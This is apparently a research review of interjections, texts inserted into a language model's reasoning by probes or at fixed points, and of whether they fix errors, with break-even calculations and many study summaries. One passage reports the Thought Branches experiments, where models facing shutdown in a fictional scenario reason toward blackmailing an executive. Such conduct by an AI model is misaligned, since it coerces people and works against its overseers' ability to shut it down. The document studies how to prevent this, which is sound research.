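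In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect factual errors in individual steps of a model's reasoning. When the probe fires, the system searches for relevant passages, inserts them and has the model rewrite the faulty step. Activations trigger the insertion, but the rewritten step replaces the error instead of appearing after it.

The PULSE probe measures how erratically a step's activations change from layer to layer. It averages the activations of all tokens in the step at each layer, then measures the angle between the averages at each pair of neighbouring layers. It divides each angle by the angle between the averages at the first and last layers in the chosen range. If the average activation turns 10° in the same direction at each of three transitions, it ends 30° from where it started, and each ratio is 1/3. If it turns 30°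 one way, 30° back and 30° forward again, it also ends 30° away, but each ratio is 1. The probe combines these ratios with a similar measure of distance. Zhao and colleagues found that false steps tended to follow more erratic paths, even among steps of similar length and structure.

The probe is a moderately good detector. On medical exam questions, its AUROC was 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B, while measures of output confidence scored between 0.53 and 0.63. On biology questions it had not been trained on, the probe scored 0.73 and 0.79, while output confidence scored between 0.47 and 0.61. At the default threshold, it caught 86% of Qwen's false steps on the medical exam, but half of its alarms were wrong.

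This imprecision matters less when the inserted text is a reference passage. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary search and a rewritten step, but the system doesn't tell the model that a true claim is wrong. With PULSE, Qwen's accuracy rose from 57% to about 82% on the medical exam questions and from 50% to 59% on difficult clinical cases. The questions had fixed answers, so the results don't show how many false statements would remain in a long, open-ended response.

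The passages explain part of the improvement. For the main experiments, GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, prepared a collection of factual statements for each set of questions. Zhao and colleagues tried to keep the answers out of them, but the smaller models still received help that an ordinary search might not provide.

Unlike the test on Gemma, this experiment included a version that inserted text without waiting for a trigger. That version searched at every reasoning step and was about as accurate as PULSE, which made 72% fewer searches. The probe therefore reduced the number of searches without noticeably improving accuracy. This may not hold for warnings and retractions, because a needless warning is more likely to do harm than a needless retrieved passage.

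Researchers disagree about whether internal signals are worth using. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, groups SeaKR with other methods that treat internal states as a more faithful sign of confidence than the text a model generates. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) argues that internal signals, in which it includes token probabilities, may not reliably indicate whether an answer is correct. If a model is confident in a wrong answer, a trigger based on uncertainty would not fire. The PULSE probe partly avoids this problem because it was trained on steps labelled as true or false, but it can still miss errors whose activations resemble those of ordinary recall.

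There are also simpler alternatives. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) found that standard measures of uncertainty gave about the same accuracy as more complex systems built to decide when to retrieve, and were often more efficient. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) has the model rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each step and combines the rating with two other checks, including how well the available documents cover the names in that step. These checks add 8% overhead to reasoning and don't require access to activations, so a company could use a similar method with a closed model.

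Better timing cannot make up for bad passages. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that irrelevant or conflicting evidence adds uncertainty, and that standard measures may miss a conflict between the evidence and the model's answer. An inserted passage could then mislead the model without triggering another interjection.

A probe can also choose a sentence that leads the model to run its own search. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict, before a model responds, whether it needs a tool such as a calculator or a search engine. Based on the prediction, the system begins the response with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question" or with one that commits the model to answering directly. Across the models they tested, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

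The researchers compared this method with standing instructions, which Prasad and colleagues did not do. Telling a model that tools were expensive reduced necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. For one small Qwen model, each call saved reduced accuracy about two and a half times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. The researchers also tried having the model reason about whether it needed a tool. The best alternative with a similar loss of accuracy saved only 4.2% of calls. Here a sentence chosen by a probe clearly worked better than a fixed instruction. But the system inserts that sentence once, before the model has written anything, to settle a choice between two actions. Persuading a model to doubt a claim it has already made may be harder.

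## Can interjections rescue a chain of reasoning that has gone wrong?

Each step in a calculation uses the results of earlier steps, so one wrong number can make the final answer wrong, whereas one false date in a long factual answer leaves most of the other claims intact. Researchers therefore judge an intervention on reasoning mainly by its effect on final answers. A run counts as rescued if its answer was wrong without the intervention and right with it, and as broken if the reverse happened.

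Recheck instructions triggered by a probe have achieved little so far. One experiment found no effect, and in another the instructions repaired at most 12% of the wrong steps that the probe flagged.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

Goel and colleagues generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four linked steps each, and planted errors in copies of them to make 1,400 traces, each consisting of a problem and its worked steps. In an invented example, a shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells a quarter of the pencils. The correct steps give 96 and then 24. If the planted error is to add instead of multiply, the first step gives 20 and the next, which uses that result, gives 5. The other planted errors were a result that was off by one, a wrong unit, a number ten times too large, and a percentage subtracted from 100.

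The researchers trained linear probes on five model variants with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-4B with and without its "thinking" mode. The probes distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.997. When the researchers left one kind of error out of the training data, the probes still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91.

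The same probes could not predict which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer. Their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing. Before the experiment, Goel and colleagues predicted that a probe firing at several steps would be a better sign of failure than a single high score, but neither measure worked. The models' stated confidence didn't help either. The ratings were mostly very high or very low, and the answers in both groups were wrong about equally often.

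These models solved only 23 to 31% of problems without planted errors. Goel and colleagues report that planted errors lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. Each model worked through 86 problems in three versions, so this is a net loss of only three to seven answers. An AUROC for predicting failure is imprecise with so few cases, although all five results were close to 0.5.

The models also wrote very little. On traces with planted errors, Qwen3-4B averaged 18 tokens without thinking and 90 with it. In *What Am I Missing?*, the same model solved 91% of school word problems without thinking, averaging 270 tokens, and 95% with thinking, averaging 2,327. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that the models in the arithmetic experiment had little opportunity to reason, so the results may not apply to models that write long solutions.

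### Three responses to an alarm

Goel and colleagues tested three responses to a firing probe:

- **Recheck:** the system adds a fixed instruction to recheck before the model writes its next step.
- **Regenerate:** the system removes the previous step and has the model write it again.
- **Sample and pick:** the model writes several versions of the current step, and the system keeps the one that the probe scores as least error-like.

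Only the recheck instruction tests the full mechanism, since the other two share its trigger but do not insert a message. The table gives the numbers of rescued and broken traces for Qwen2.5-3B, in that order.

| Planted error | Traces | Recheck | Regenerate | Sample and pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 16 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Off by one | 13 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 0 |
| Ten times too large | 9 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
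| Wrong operation | 16 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong percentage | 11 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Total | 65 | 0 / 0 | 21 / 16 | 4 / 1 |

The only other count is for Llama-3.1-8B, where sampling and picking rescued four traces and broke none.

Goel and colleagues write in their abstract that the recheck instruction broke correct traces at roughly the rate it rescued wrong ones, which is true only in the sense that both counts were zero. In the body of the paper, they write that it neither broke correct traces nor rescued wrong ones, which matches the table.

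These counts are too small to establish a benefit. If rescues and breaks were equally likely, four changes would all be rescues one time in 16, and a split at least as favourable as 21 to 16 would occur about one time in four. Regeneration looks promising for wrong units, but that result comes from 16 traces. Sampling and picking also took roughly ten times as much compute.

Regeneration probably broke right answers at a higher rate than it rescued wrong ones. If Qwen2.5-3B originally got about 20 of the 65 traces right, in line with its accuracy on clean problems, then regeneration broke 16 of those 20 (80%) and rescued 21 of the other 45 (47%). It rescued more answers than it broke only because so many were wrong to begin with.

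Regeneration also reduced how often the probe fired on traces with planted errors, from 96–100% to 32–39%. Accuracy did not rise by a matching amount, so a system that counted a repair as successful whenever the probe stopped firing would overestimate how many had worked.

### The break-even rule

Whether an intervention helps overall depends on the trigger, on what happens after it fires, and on how often the model fails without help. Let b be the share of runs that would fail, and let r and f be the trigger's recall and false-alarm rate, as before. Among the flagged runs, the intervention rescues a share s of the failing ones and breaks a share k of the successful ones. The change in accuracy is

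b·r·s − (1 − b)·f·k.

The first product is the share of all runs that the intervention rescues, and the second is the share that it breaks. The intervention helps if

b / (1 − b) > (f·k) / (r·s).

The next table applies the rule to 1,000 invented runs, with rescue and break rates both set at 20%. The selective trigger has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the unselective trigger fires on every run.

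| | Selective, 30% fail | Selective, 5% fail | Unselective, 30% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing runs flagged | 240 of 300 | 40 of 50 | 300 of 300 |
| Rescued | 48 | 8 | 60 |
| Successful runs flagged | 70 of 700 | 95 of 950 | 700 of 700 |
| Broken | 14 | 19 | 140 |
| Change in accuracy | +3.4 points | −1.1 points | −8.0 points |

With the selective trigger, the intervention helps only if more than about 11% of runs would otherwise fail. A model that fails less often than that needs a better trigger or a safer intervention. For a system that intervenes on every run, Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that the rescue rate must be more than three times the break rate if the model is already right 75% of the time, and more than 19 times if it is right 95% of the time.

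A trigger that fires at random has equal recall and false-alarm rates. If both equal q, the change in accuracy is q × (b·s − (1 − b)·k), so changing how often the trigger fires changes the size of the effect but cannot turn a loss into a gain. The probes in the arithmetic experiment had this problem on traces with planted errors, because they fired on nearly all of them whether or not the model was going to recover.

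Such a probe could still be a useful trigger if models failed much more often on corrupted contexts than on clean ones, but for these models the difference was small. If half of 1,000 contexts are corrupt, and the model fails on 76% of those and 70% of the clean ones, it fails on 730 runs in total. A probe that detects corruption perfectly would flag 380 of those failing runs (52%) and 120 of the 270 successful ones (44%). With a stronger model that failed on 60% of corrupted contexts and 5% of clean ones, the same probe would flag 92% of failing runs and 30% of successful ones.

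The rule also shows that the regeneration result might transfer poorly. If a model solved half of its traces, regenerating on every alarm would lower its accuracy by about 17 points at the estimated rates of 47% rescued and 80% broken.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., 2026) gives a shorter version of the rule. It combines recall and rescue rate into a recovery rate, R = r·s, and false-alarm and break rates into a disruption rate, D = f·k. Intervention then helps if b > D / (R + D). The paper's trigger was a separate critic model that predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but intervening on its predictions lowered one agent's success rate by 26 points. The paper recommends estimating these rates before deployment by running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention. For a reliable model, a pilot of that size gives only a rough estimate, because at a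 failure rate of 5%, 50 tasks would include just two or three failures from which to estimate the recovery rate.

### Predicting the mistake itself

A probe can be more selective if it is trained to predict mistakes instead of corrupted contexts. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun and colleagues trained a small neural network as a probe on activations from Gemma 2 2B solving three-digit additions. The probe used the activation at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its result, to predict whether the first digit would be wrong.

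The researchers then used this probe to test the full mechanism on single addition steps from school word problems. When the probe flagged a step, the system let the model finish it, then added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and the same sum for the model to redo. Out of 685 steps, the probe flagged 178 that were wrong and 22 that were right. The best messages fixed 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and broke none of the right ones. The most strongly worded message fixed 16 and broke one.

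This worked better than the recheck instruction did in the experiment with planted errors. The probe identified the faulty step, and the message told the model which sum to repeat. The benefit was still small, at about 3% of all steps, and Sun and colleagues did not measure how many final answers it changed. None of the 22 false alarms led to a broken step, but with so few cases the true break rate could be as high as about 13%.

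Even a perfect trigger can't help much if the model rarely corrects itself. With a recall of 100% and no false alarms, the rule reduces to a gain of b·s. Yuan and colleagues tested this case by asking two Qwen models to revise only the solutions that were actually wrong. Accuracy rose from 60% to 61% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 70% to 71% for the 7-billion-parameter one, so the rescue rates were only about 3%. Without perfect knowledge of which solutions were wrong, revision lowered accuracy by 3 points for both models. (Yuan and colleagues label this result "always retry" in a table, but in the text they describe it as revision of flagged solutions.)

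The probe was not the main obstacle, at least for the smaller model, where it predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95. But it was a weak guide for choosing among complete solutions. In 12 attempts at each problem, the smaller model found a right answer at least once for 88% of problems. Choosing by probe score gave an accuracy of 62%, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer. This gives reason to doubt that sampling and picking would keep its small advantage in a larger test, although that method compares single steps, not complete solutions.

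*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for low rescue rates. The researchers took wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and had the models continue each solution several times from many different points. In more than half of the wrong solutions, which the researchers call capability gaps, the models almost never reached the right answer, even when they started again from the beginning. In others, called near misses, the models could still reach the right answer from points throughout the solution. In the rest, they could reach it until one particular step, after which almost every continuation failed.

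A bare request to recheck seems unlikely to help a model solve a problem beyond its ability, because it adds no information the model lacks. It has a better chance when the attempt is nearly right, or just after the step that ruins a solution. But the researchers did not insert any text, so they did not test whether such a request would make more continuations succeed.

The main probe predicted whether an answer was wrong with an AUROC of 0.81, only slightly better than a classifier that used features of the text. At a midpoint threshold on the 8-billion-parameter model, it failed to flag 47% of near misses and 81% of solutions ruined by a single step. No single probe located the ruinous step more accurately than a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length. A system that used these probes would often fail to intervene in solutions ruined by a single step, and would not reliably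 insert its text in the right place.

### Asking a question

An interjection can also include the answer to a question about the reasoning. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu used a probe to decide when a "student" model should ask a "teacher" model such a question. At intervals, the student writes several possible questions about its current step. The probe reads the student's activations before and after each question and predicts how likely the student is to reach the right final answer. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the system sends the teacher the question with the highest prediction. The student then rewrites the step with the teacher's reply in its context.

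As in PULSE, the new step replaces the old one. In the system's more selective version, a separate model first scores the reasoning steps and chooses which ones the probe should check.

The table below compares the policies. The changes are in percentage points and are averages calculated from the researchers' results, which they split by whether the student's usual answer was right or wrong.

| Policy | Interrupted runs that were wrong | Change on wrong runs | Change on right runs | Net change on interrupted runs |
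|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular intervals, no gate | 21% | +6.9 | −2.3 | −0.4 |
| Regular intervals, probe gate | 30% | +7.6 | −5.1 | −1.3 |
| Weak steps only, probe gate | 51% | +7.4 | −7.4 | +0.2 |

The most selective policy was much better at finding wrong runs, but it gained almost nothing because the damage it did to right runs offset the benefit. The break-even rule assumes a fixed break rate, but here the harm to each interrupted right run grew as the policy became more selective. One likely reason is that the right runs it flagged were easier to disturb. The comparison is imperfect because the version without a gate covered only one of the three problem sets.

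Some of the changes in both directions may also be chance. A model that happens to answer correctly five times out of five will often do slightly worse on another five attempts, even without an intervention, and a model that gets all five wrong cannot do any worse the next time.

In most of these tests, the teacher was the same model as the student and had the same information. It was also instructed not to reveal the final answer. On one set of problems, a simple text search classed only 3 to 6% of its replies as corrections and 22 to 25% as confirmations. The replies may therefore have added little beyond a suggestion that something was wrong.

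The researchers also tried using a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, as a teacher to answer questions from the student, Qwen3-1.7B. When the system asked at regular intervals for five rounds, the student did worse than when it answered its own questions, so better information was apparently not enough when the system kept interrupting. With the more selective policy, the stronger teacher helped slightly.

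### Adding new information

Inserted text can have a much larger effect if it includes a solution. Reitich gave one model another model's worked solution to each of 500 arithmetic problems and had it solve the problem again. The experiment had no trigger, so it tested only the inserted text and not the full mechanism.

New information helps when it is more reliable than what the model would have written. Solutions from Llama 3.2 corrected 263 of Mistral's 327 wrong answers and made 10 of its 173 right answers wrong, raising Mistral's accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. Mistral's solutions corrected 32 of Llama's 81 wrong answers but made 114 of its 419 right answers wrong, lowering Llama's accuracy from 83.8% to 67.4%.

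Mistral's large gain may also simply reflect Llama's greater ability. Mistral's final accuracy was only 1.4 points above what Llama achieved alone, so a developer could have gotten nearly the same result by using Llama from the start. Inserting a stronger model's work makes more sense when that model is too expensive to run on every problem, in which case the trigger has to select the problems that justify the cost.

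Adding material to the prompt can also make a correct answer wrong. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that had passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them on its own and 100 when the prompt included material from another model.

A correction can fail in the same way when it relies on contaminated reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studied models under sustained pressure from an attacker to change their answers. When a judge model found that the final answer did not match the reasoning, the system generated a new answer from that reasoning. The judge was good at detecting these mismatches, but on two sets of multiple-choice questions the new answers did harm in 56% and 35% of interventions and corrected an error in only 13% and 19%. The reasoning often contained both the right option and the one the attacker was pushing. This trigger used text instead of activations,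 but a probe would face the same problem if the system drew its correction from the same reasoning.

A selective trigger can make even an unreliable helper useful. If the system had shown Mistral's solutions to Llama only on the 81 problems that Llama got wrong, it would have kept the 32 rescues and avoided all 114 breaks. Accuracy would have risen by 6.4 points instead of falling by 16.4. A realistic trigger would keep only part of that gain. With 80% recall, and the same rescue and break rates among flagged problems, it would need a false-alarm rate below about 22% to raise accuracy.

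## When does a prompt to reconsider make a model correct itself?

An instruction to recheck supplies no new facts, so it works only if the model can find and fix the mistake when told to look for it. In most research on this ability, the experimenters insert a word or sentence at a point they chose in advance, instead of using a probe to trigger it. This tests the inserted text but not the full mechanism.

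Early results were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models could not improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they received outside feedback, such as the results of running a program they had written. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that models became less accurate after a user challenged their answers.

Reasoning models, trained to write long reasoning before they answer, often reconsider their own steps without a prompt. This helps them catch mistakes, but it also means that inserting "Wait" helps less.

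### Errors that models fix only in someone else's text

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it fails to use that knowledge. To distinguish these cases, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same wrong answer either in the model's own unfinished response or in the user's message. In one example, the response began by stating that 1 + 1 = 3, and the model added nothing more. When the user's message contained the same claim, the model corrected it.

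Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − A_own / A_user,

where A_own is the share of runs that end with the right answer when the error is in the model's response, and A_user is the share when the error is in the user's message. If these are 20% and 80%, the blind spot is 75%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. The closed model Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41%.

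Adding "Wait" directly after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. The table shows how often the 14 models reached the right answer.

| Where the error was | Trivial questions | School word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's response | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's response, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Model's response, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
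| Model's response, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

These results probably overstate how much "Wait" would help in practice. Every run started from a wrong answer, so the test measured how often the word led the model to correct itself, but not how often it would make the model abandon a right answer. In terms of the break-even rule, this is equivalent to a trigger with no false alarms. About half of the trivial questions had only two possible answers, such as which of two numbers is smaller, so any change of answer was a correction. The word problems are better evidence because the model had to work out the right answer.

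Models are also much worse at fixing mistakes they make naturally. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected in mathematics and factual answers, then showed each model its own errors in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8% of cases, close to the rescue rates of about 3% and 12% in the earlier experiments with recheck instructions. Many natural errors probably come from a lack of knowledge or ability.

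Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example answers used to train ordinary chat models, the median answer contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "Hmm". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning examples, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. A small part of the reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors, but its accuracy after errors in its own response also rose, from 2% to 36% on word problems. Over 98% of the examples came from subjects other than mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of rechecking.

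Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. On problems with planted errors, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 12% of runs with thinking mode off, 84% with it on, and 87% with it off but "Wait" added. Adding one word can therefore help about as much as thinking mode when a model would not otherwise recheck the errors.

Tsui also found a direction in the activations that separates errors in the model's response from errors in the user's message. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along this direction raised accuracy on word problems from 2% to as much as 31%. Adding "Wait" also improved correction, but it barely moved the activations in that direction. Making an error look like someone else's therefore seems to work differently from prompting a recheck, and combining the two might help more than either alone.

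### Making a model think for longer

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 examples of reasoning. They then used budget forcing, adding "Wait" when the model was about to stop, whether its answer was right or wrong. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" was added, it reread the question and found three.

The gains were much smaller than in Tsui's experiment:

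| Test | Questions | Without "Wait" | With "Wait" | Net gain in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics competition) | 30 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 2 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 500 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 198 | 56.6% | 59.6% | 6 |

Net gains don't show how many wrong answers the insertions corrected and how many correct answers they made wrong. The improvement on AIME levelled off at six insertions, and a model blocked too many times from ending its reasoning could get stuck in a repetitive loop.

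Later work was less favourable. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that adding "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. On most problems the answers barely changed, but on some the models switched back and forth between answers, so whether the final answer was right depended partly on when the insertions stopped.

*Budget Internalization* (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, after training it to reason within a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The researchers discarded its final answer, added "Wait" and had it continue the same reasoning. The model used more tokens, but the extra tokens did not restore the gains that longer reasoning normally brings.

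One likely reason is that reasoning models already write such words very often. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) counted an average of 106 words like "wait" and "but" per response across 6,023 responses. About 37% of them were "wait", or roughly 40 per response. The paper describes cases where repeated self-questioning left the model stuck, and found that removing these words often made reasoning more efficient. One more "Wait" gives such a model almost no information. A message that names a suspicious step could still help, because the model may not have singled out that step.

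### Models that interrupt themselves

Models sometimes return to the question without any inserted text, even while activation steering is pushing them off topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five open models this way as the models answered 38 "explain how" questions. They steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many components, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

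In one run, researchers boosted a feature for body positions while Llama-3.3-70B explained how to calculate probability. The model began describing standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to probability while the feature was still boosted.

Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, marked where each answer explicitly started again and scored every attempt. Silent recoveries did not count. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

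| Condition | Answers with a restart | Answers with a successful restart | Success rate of restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| Steered, 26 features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| Steered, with an instruction to watch for drift | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |

The four smaller models restarted successfully in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers from the models contained a restart.

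The researchers found the 26 features by comparing answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts by 25%, while removing random features with similar activity did not reduce successful restarts, so the 26 features appear to play a causal role. They were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic passages before a restart as in answers without one. A probe might use this signal as a trigger, but about half of the features responded to on-topic text about as strongly as to off-topic text, or more strongly, so the set is not a clean detector of drift.

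The standing instruction told the model to stop and get back on track, but relied on it to notice when it was going off topic. With the instruction, the model restarted over four times as often, but each restart was no more likely to succeed. The figures cover only steered answers, so they don't show whether the instruction would cause needless restarts in normal ones.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect. When McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often but succeeded at the same rate.

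The researchers also tested whether the model needs to detect the steering to restart. They copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers into the response of an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B and let it continue. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of runs, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model on the same questions, so the off-topic text alone was enough to trigger a restart.

About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts succeeded, compared with about half under steering. For an easy task like returning to the question, the main difficulty seems to be getting the model to restart, which an interjection could do. However, the runs in which a model restarts unprompted may be easier to recover, so forcing a restart in the others might succeed less often.

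McKenzie and colleagues then studied what kept the steered model on topic after a restart by scoring the relevance of its text in 447 successful cases. The model's own text after the restart scored 54.5. When the researchers instead gave the model an equally long on-topic passage and let it continue under the same steering, it scored 30.4. With neither, it scored 8.7. An explicit correction may therefore help the model stay on topic more than an equal amount of ordinary on-topic text does. The comparison may favour the model's own text, though, since the researchers selected cases in which the correction worked.

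### Inserted words and the model's own words

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether inserted sentences work as well as a model's own. In its fictional scenario, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and will shut the model down within minutes. The researchers collected reasoning that had led four models to blackmail the executive, and inserted sentences that might prevent the blackmail by expressing doubt, ethical concerns or a wish to pause.

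Some sentences were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in a different context. To get the last kind, called resampled sentences, the researchers had the model write several continuations from the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

Resampled sentences reduced blackmail by up to 100%, while the other kinds had effects close to zero. The pattern was similar in a whistleblowing scenario and when the researchers inserted sentences at random points. Sentences written by an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities were still less effective than resampled ones.

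The researchers also classified how the model reacted in the 128 characters after each insertion, and repeated this with mathematics problems:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
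| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan nearly as often as resampled ones but had little effect on its final decision. This may be because a general expression of doubt can change a model's next step without steering it towards a better one. In one example, after a handwritten question about whether this was the right approach, the model's reasoning moved from the executive's passcode to the option of telling his colleagues about the affair.

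Models ignored handwritten sentences least often in mathematics. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. This is encouraging for fixed recheck phrases, but a model that changes its plan may still get the wrong answer.

Models can also disown text that someone else has put in their response. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) forced Claude models to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the activation pattern for "bread" before the word appeared, the models accepted the word as intentional more often and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the word had no similar effect.

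Lindsey concludes that the models check their earlier activations to judge whether a word was their own. If so, a model might treat an interjection as foreign when nothing in its earlier activations pointed towards it. But a random word is far more out of place than a relevant doubt. The models also disowned the word only when asked about it, and an interjection system includes no such question.

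Other researchers dispute how much of this is introspection. Most of the dispute concerns a related experiment in which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time. For the post *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reran existing experiments of this kind on many models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection, adding that outsiders cannot directly test the closed models most likely to have the ability.

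*Introspection or entropy?* examines whether an injected concept makes open models more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including unrelated factual ones. The post concludes that current open models do not meet its criteria for introspection.

*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026), however, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied that anyone had injected a concept, even though its activations contained clear signs of detection. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

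The outcome of this debate matters less for interjections, because a model can detect an out-of-place sentence from the text alone. Prasad and colleagues saw this when their model addressed whoever had inserted the text. A sentence that fits what the model was already writing is less likely to cause this reaction, whatever the mechanism.

### Wording, position and content

A good cue is probably one that the model already tends to use. When Tsui placed errors in reasoning models' responses to word problems, QwQ-32B's next word was "Wait" 73% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1's most common next word was "But". Designers could choose a cue for each model by checking how it begins its own corrections.

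A system could also use the resampling method from Macar and colleagues. When the probe fires, the system would draw several possible next sentences from the model and insert one that expresses doubt about the flagged step. Each alarm would require generating a few extra sentences, and the method would fail if the model never expressed doubt at that point.

Text from a second model can help a model that is stuck. *It Takes 8 Tokens* (2026) selected problems that a model had failed in four attempts, and inserted short passages written by a second model. With no insertion, the first model solved 18% of these problems at least once in eight further attempts. Inserting 8 tokens at position 50 raised this to 23%, and inserting 16 raised it to 27%. The passages continued the reasoning and were not warnings, and the experiment had no trigger.

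Early insertions helped most, which agrees with evidence that models often settle on an answer long before they stop writing. This is a problem for activation-triggered interjections, because they can be inserted only after a sign of an error appears, and by then the model may have already settled on its answer.

Placing the text inside the reasoning may also help. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* found that when models computed new tokens, they gave more weight, called attention, to instructions inserted there than to instructions in the prompt. But more attention does not guarantee more influence, and McKenzie and colleagues got a large effect from an instruction in the prompt.

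The interjection should identify the error where possible. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models were poor at locating mistakes but could correct them when given their location. A bare "Wait" doesn't include the location, but a probe that scores individual steps or claims can provide it.

It may also help to present the error as someone else's and the correction as the model's own. Prasad and colleagues' system presents the draft as a student's work and inserts the correction in the first person.

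Presenting a draft as someone else's questionable work may also make a model more willing to reject correct answers. In *Are You Sure?*, models became less accurate when a user challenged them. Tsui's experiment contained no correct answers, so it can't show how often this would happen.

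## Can interjections stop errors from building up in long contexts?

An early mistake in a long task can make later mistakes more likely, which researchers call an error cascade. An interjection that stopped a cascade would prevent several errors. In long factual answers, interjections reduced errors in later text, but the claims in such answers depend on one another much less than the steps of a long task do.

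No one seems to have tested the full mechanism on long conversations or agent tasks. The evidence comes from experiments that insert text without an activation trigger, or that study how errors spread without trying to stop them. These experiments suggest that errors spread, and that a correction works less well when the error stays in the context.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If interjections catch and fix half of the mistakes, accuracy per step rises to 99.5% and the chance of success rises to 0.995^100, or about 61%.

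With accuracy p per step, the chance of completing t steps is p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a 50% chance of success, the longest task a model can handle, H, is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 138 steps at 99.5%, so halving the error rate doubles H.

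Errors caused by false alarms build up in the same way. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1 here, so if the interjections also broke 1 correct step in 200, accuracy per step would fall back to about 99%, erasing the gain.

The formula assumes that accuracy is constant, steps are independent and models never recover from a mistake, none of which is true of real models. Cascades matter most in tasks that can still succeed after a few mistakes, because when one mistake is enough to fail the task, later ones don't change the outcome.

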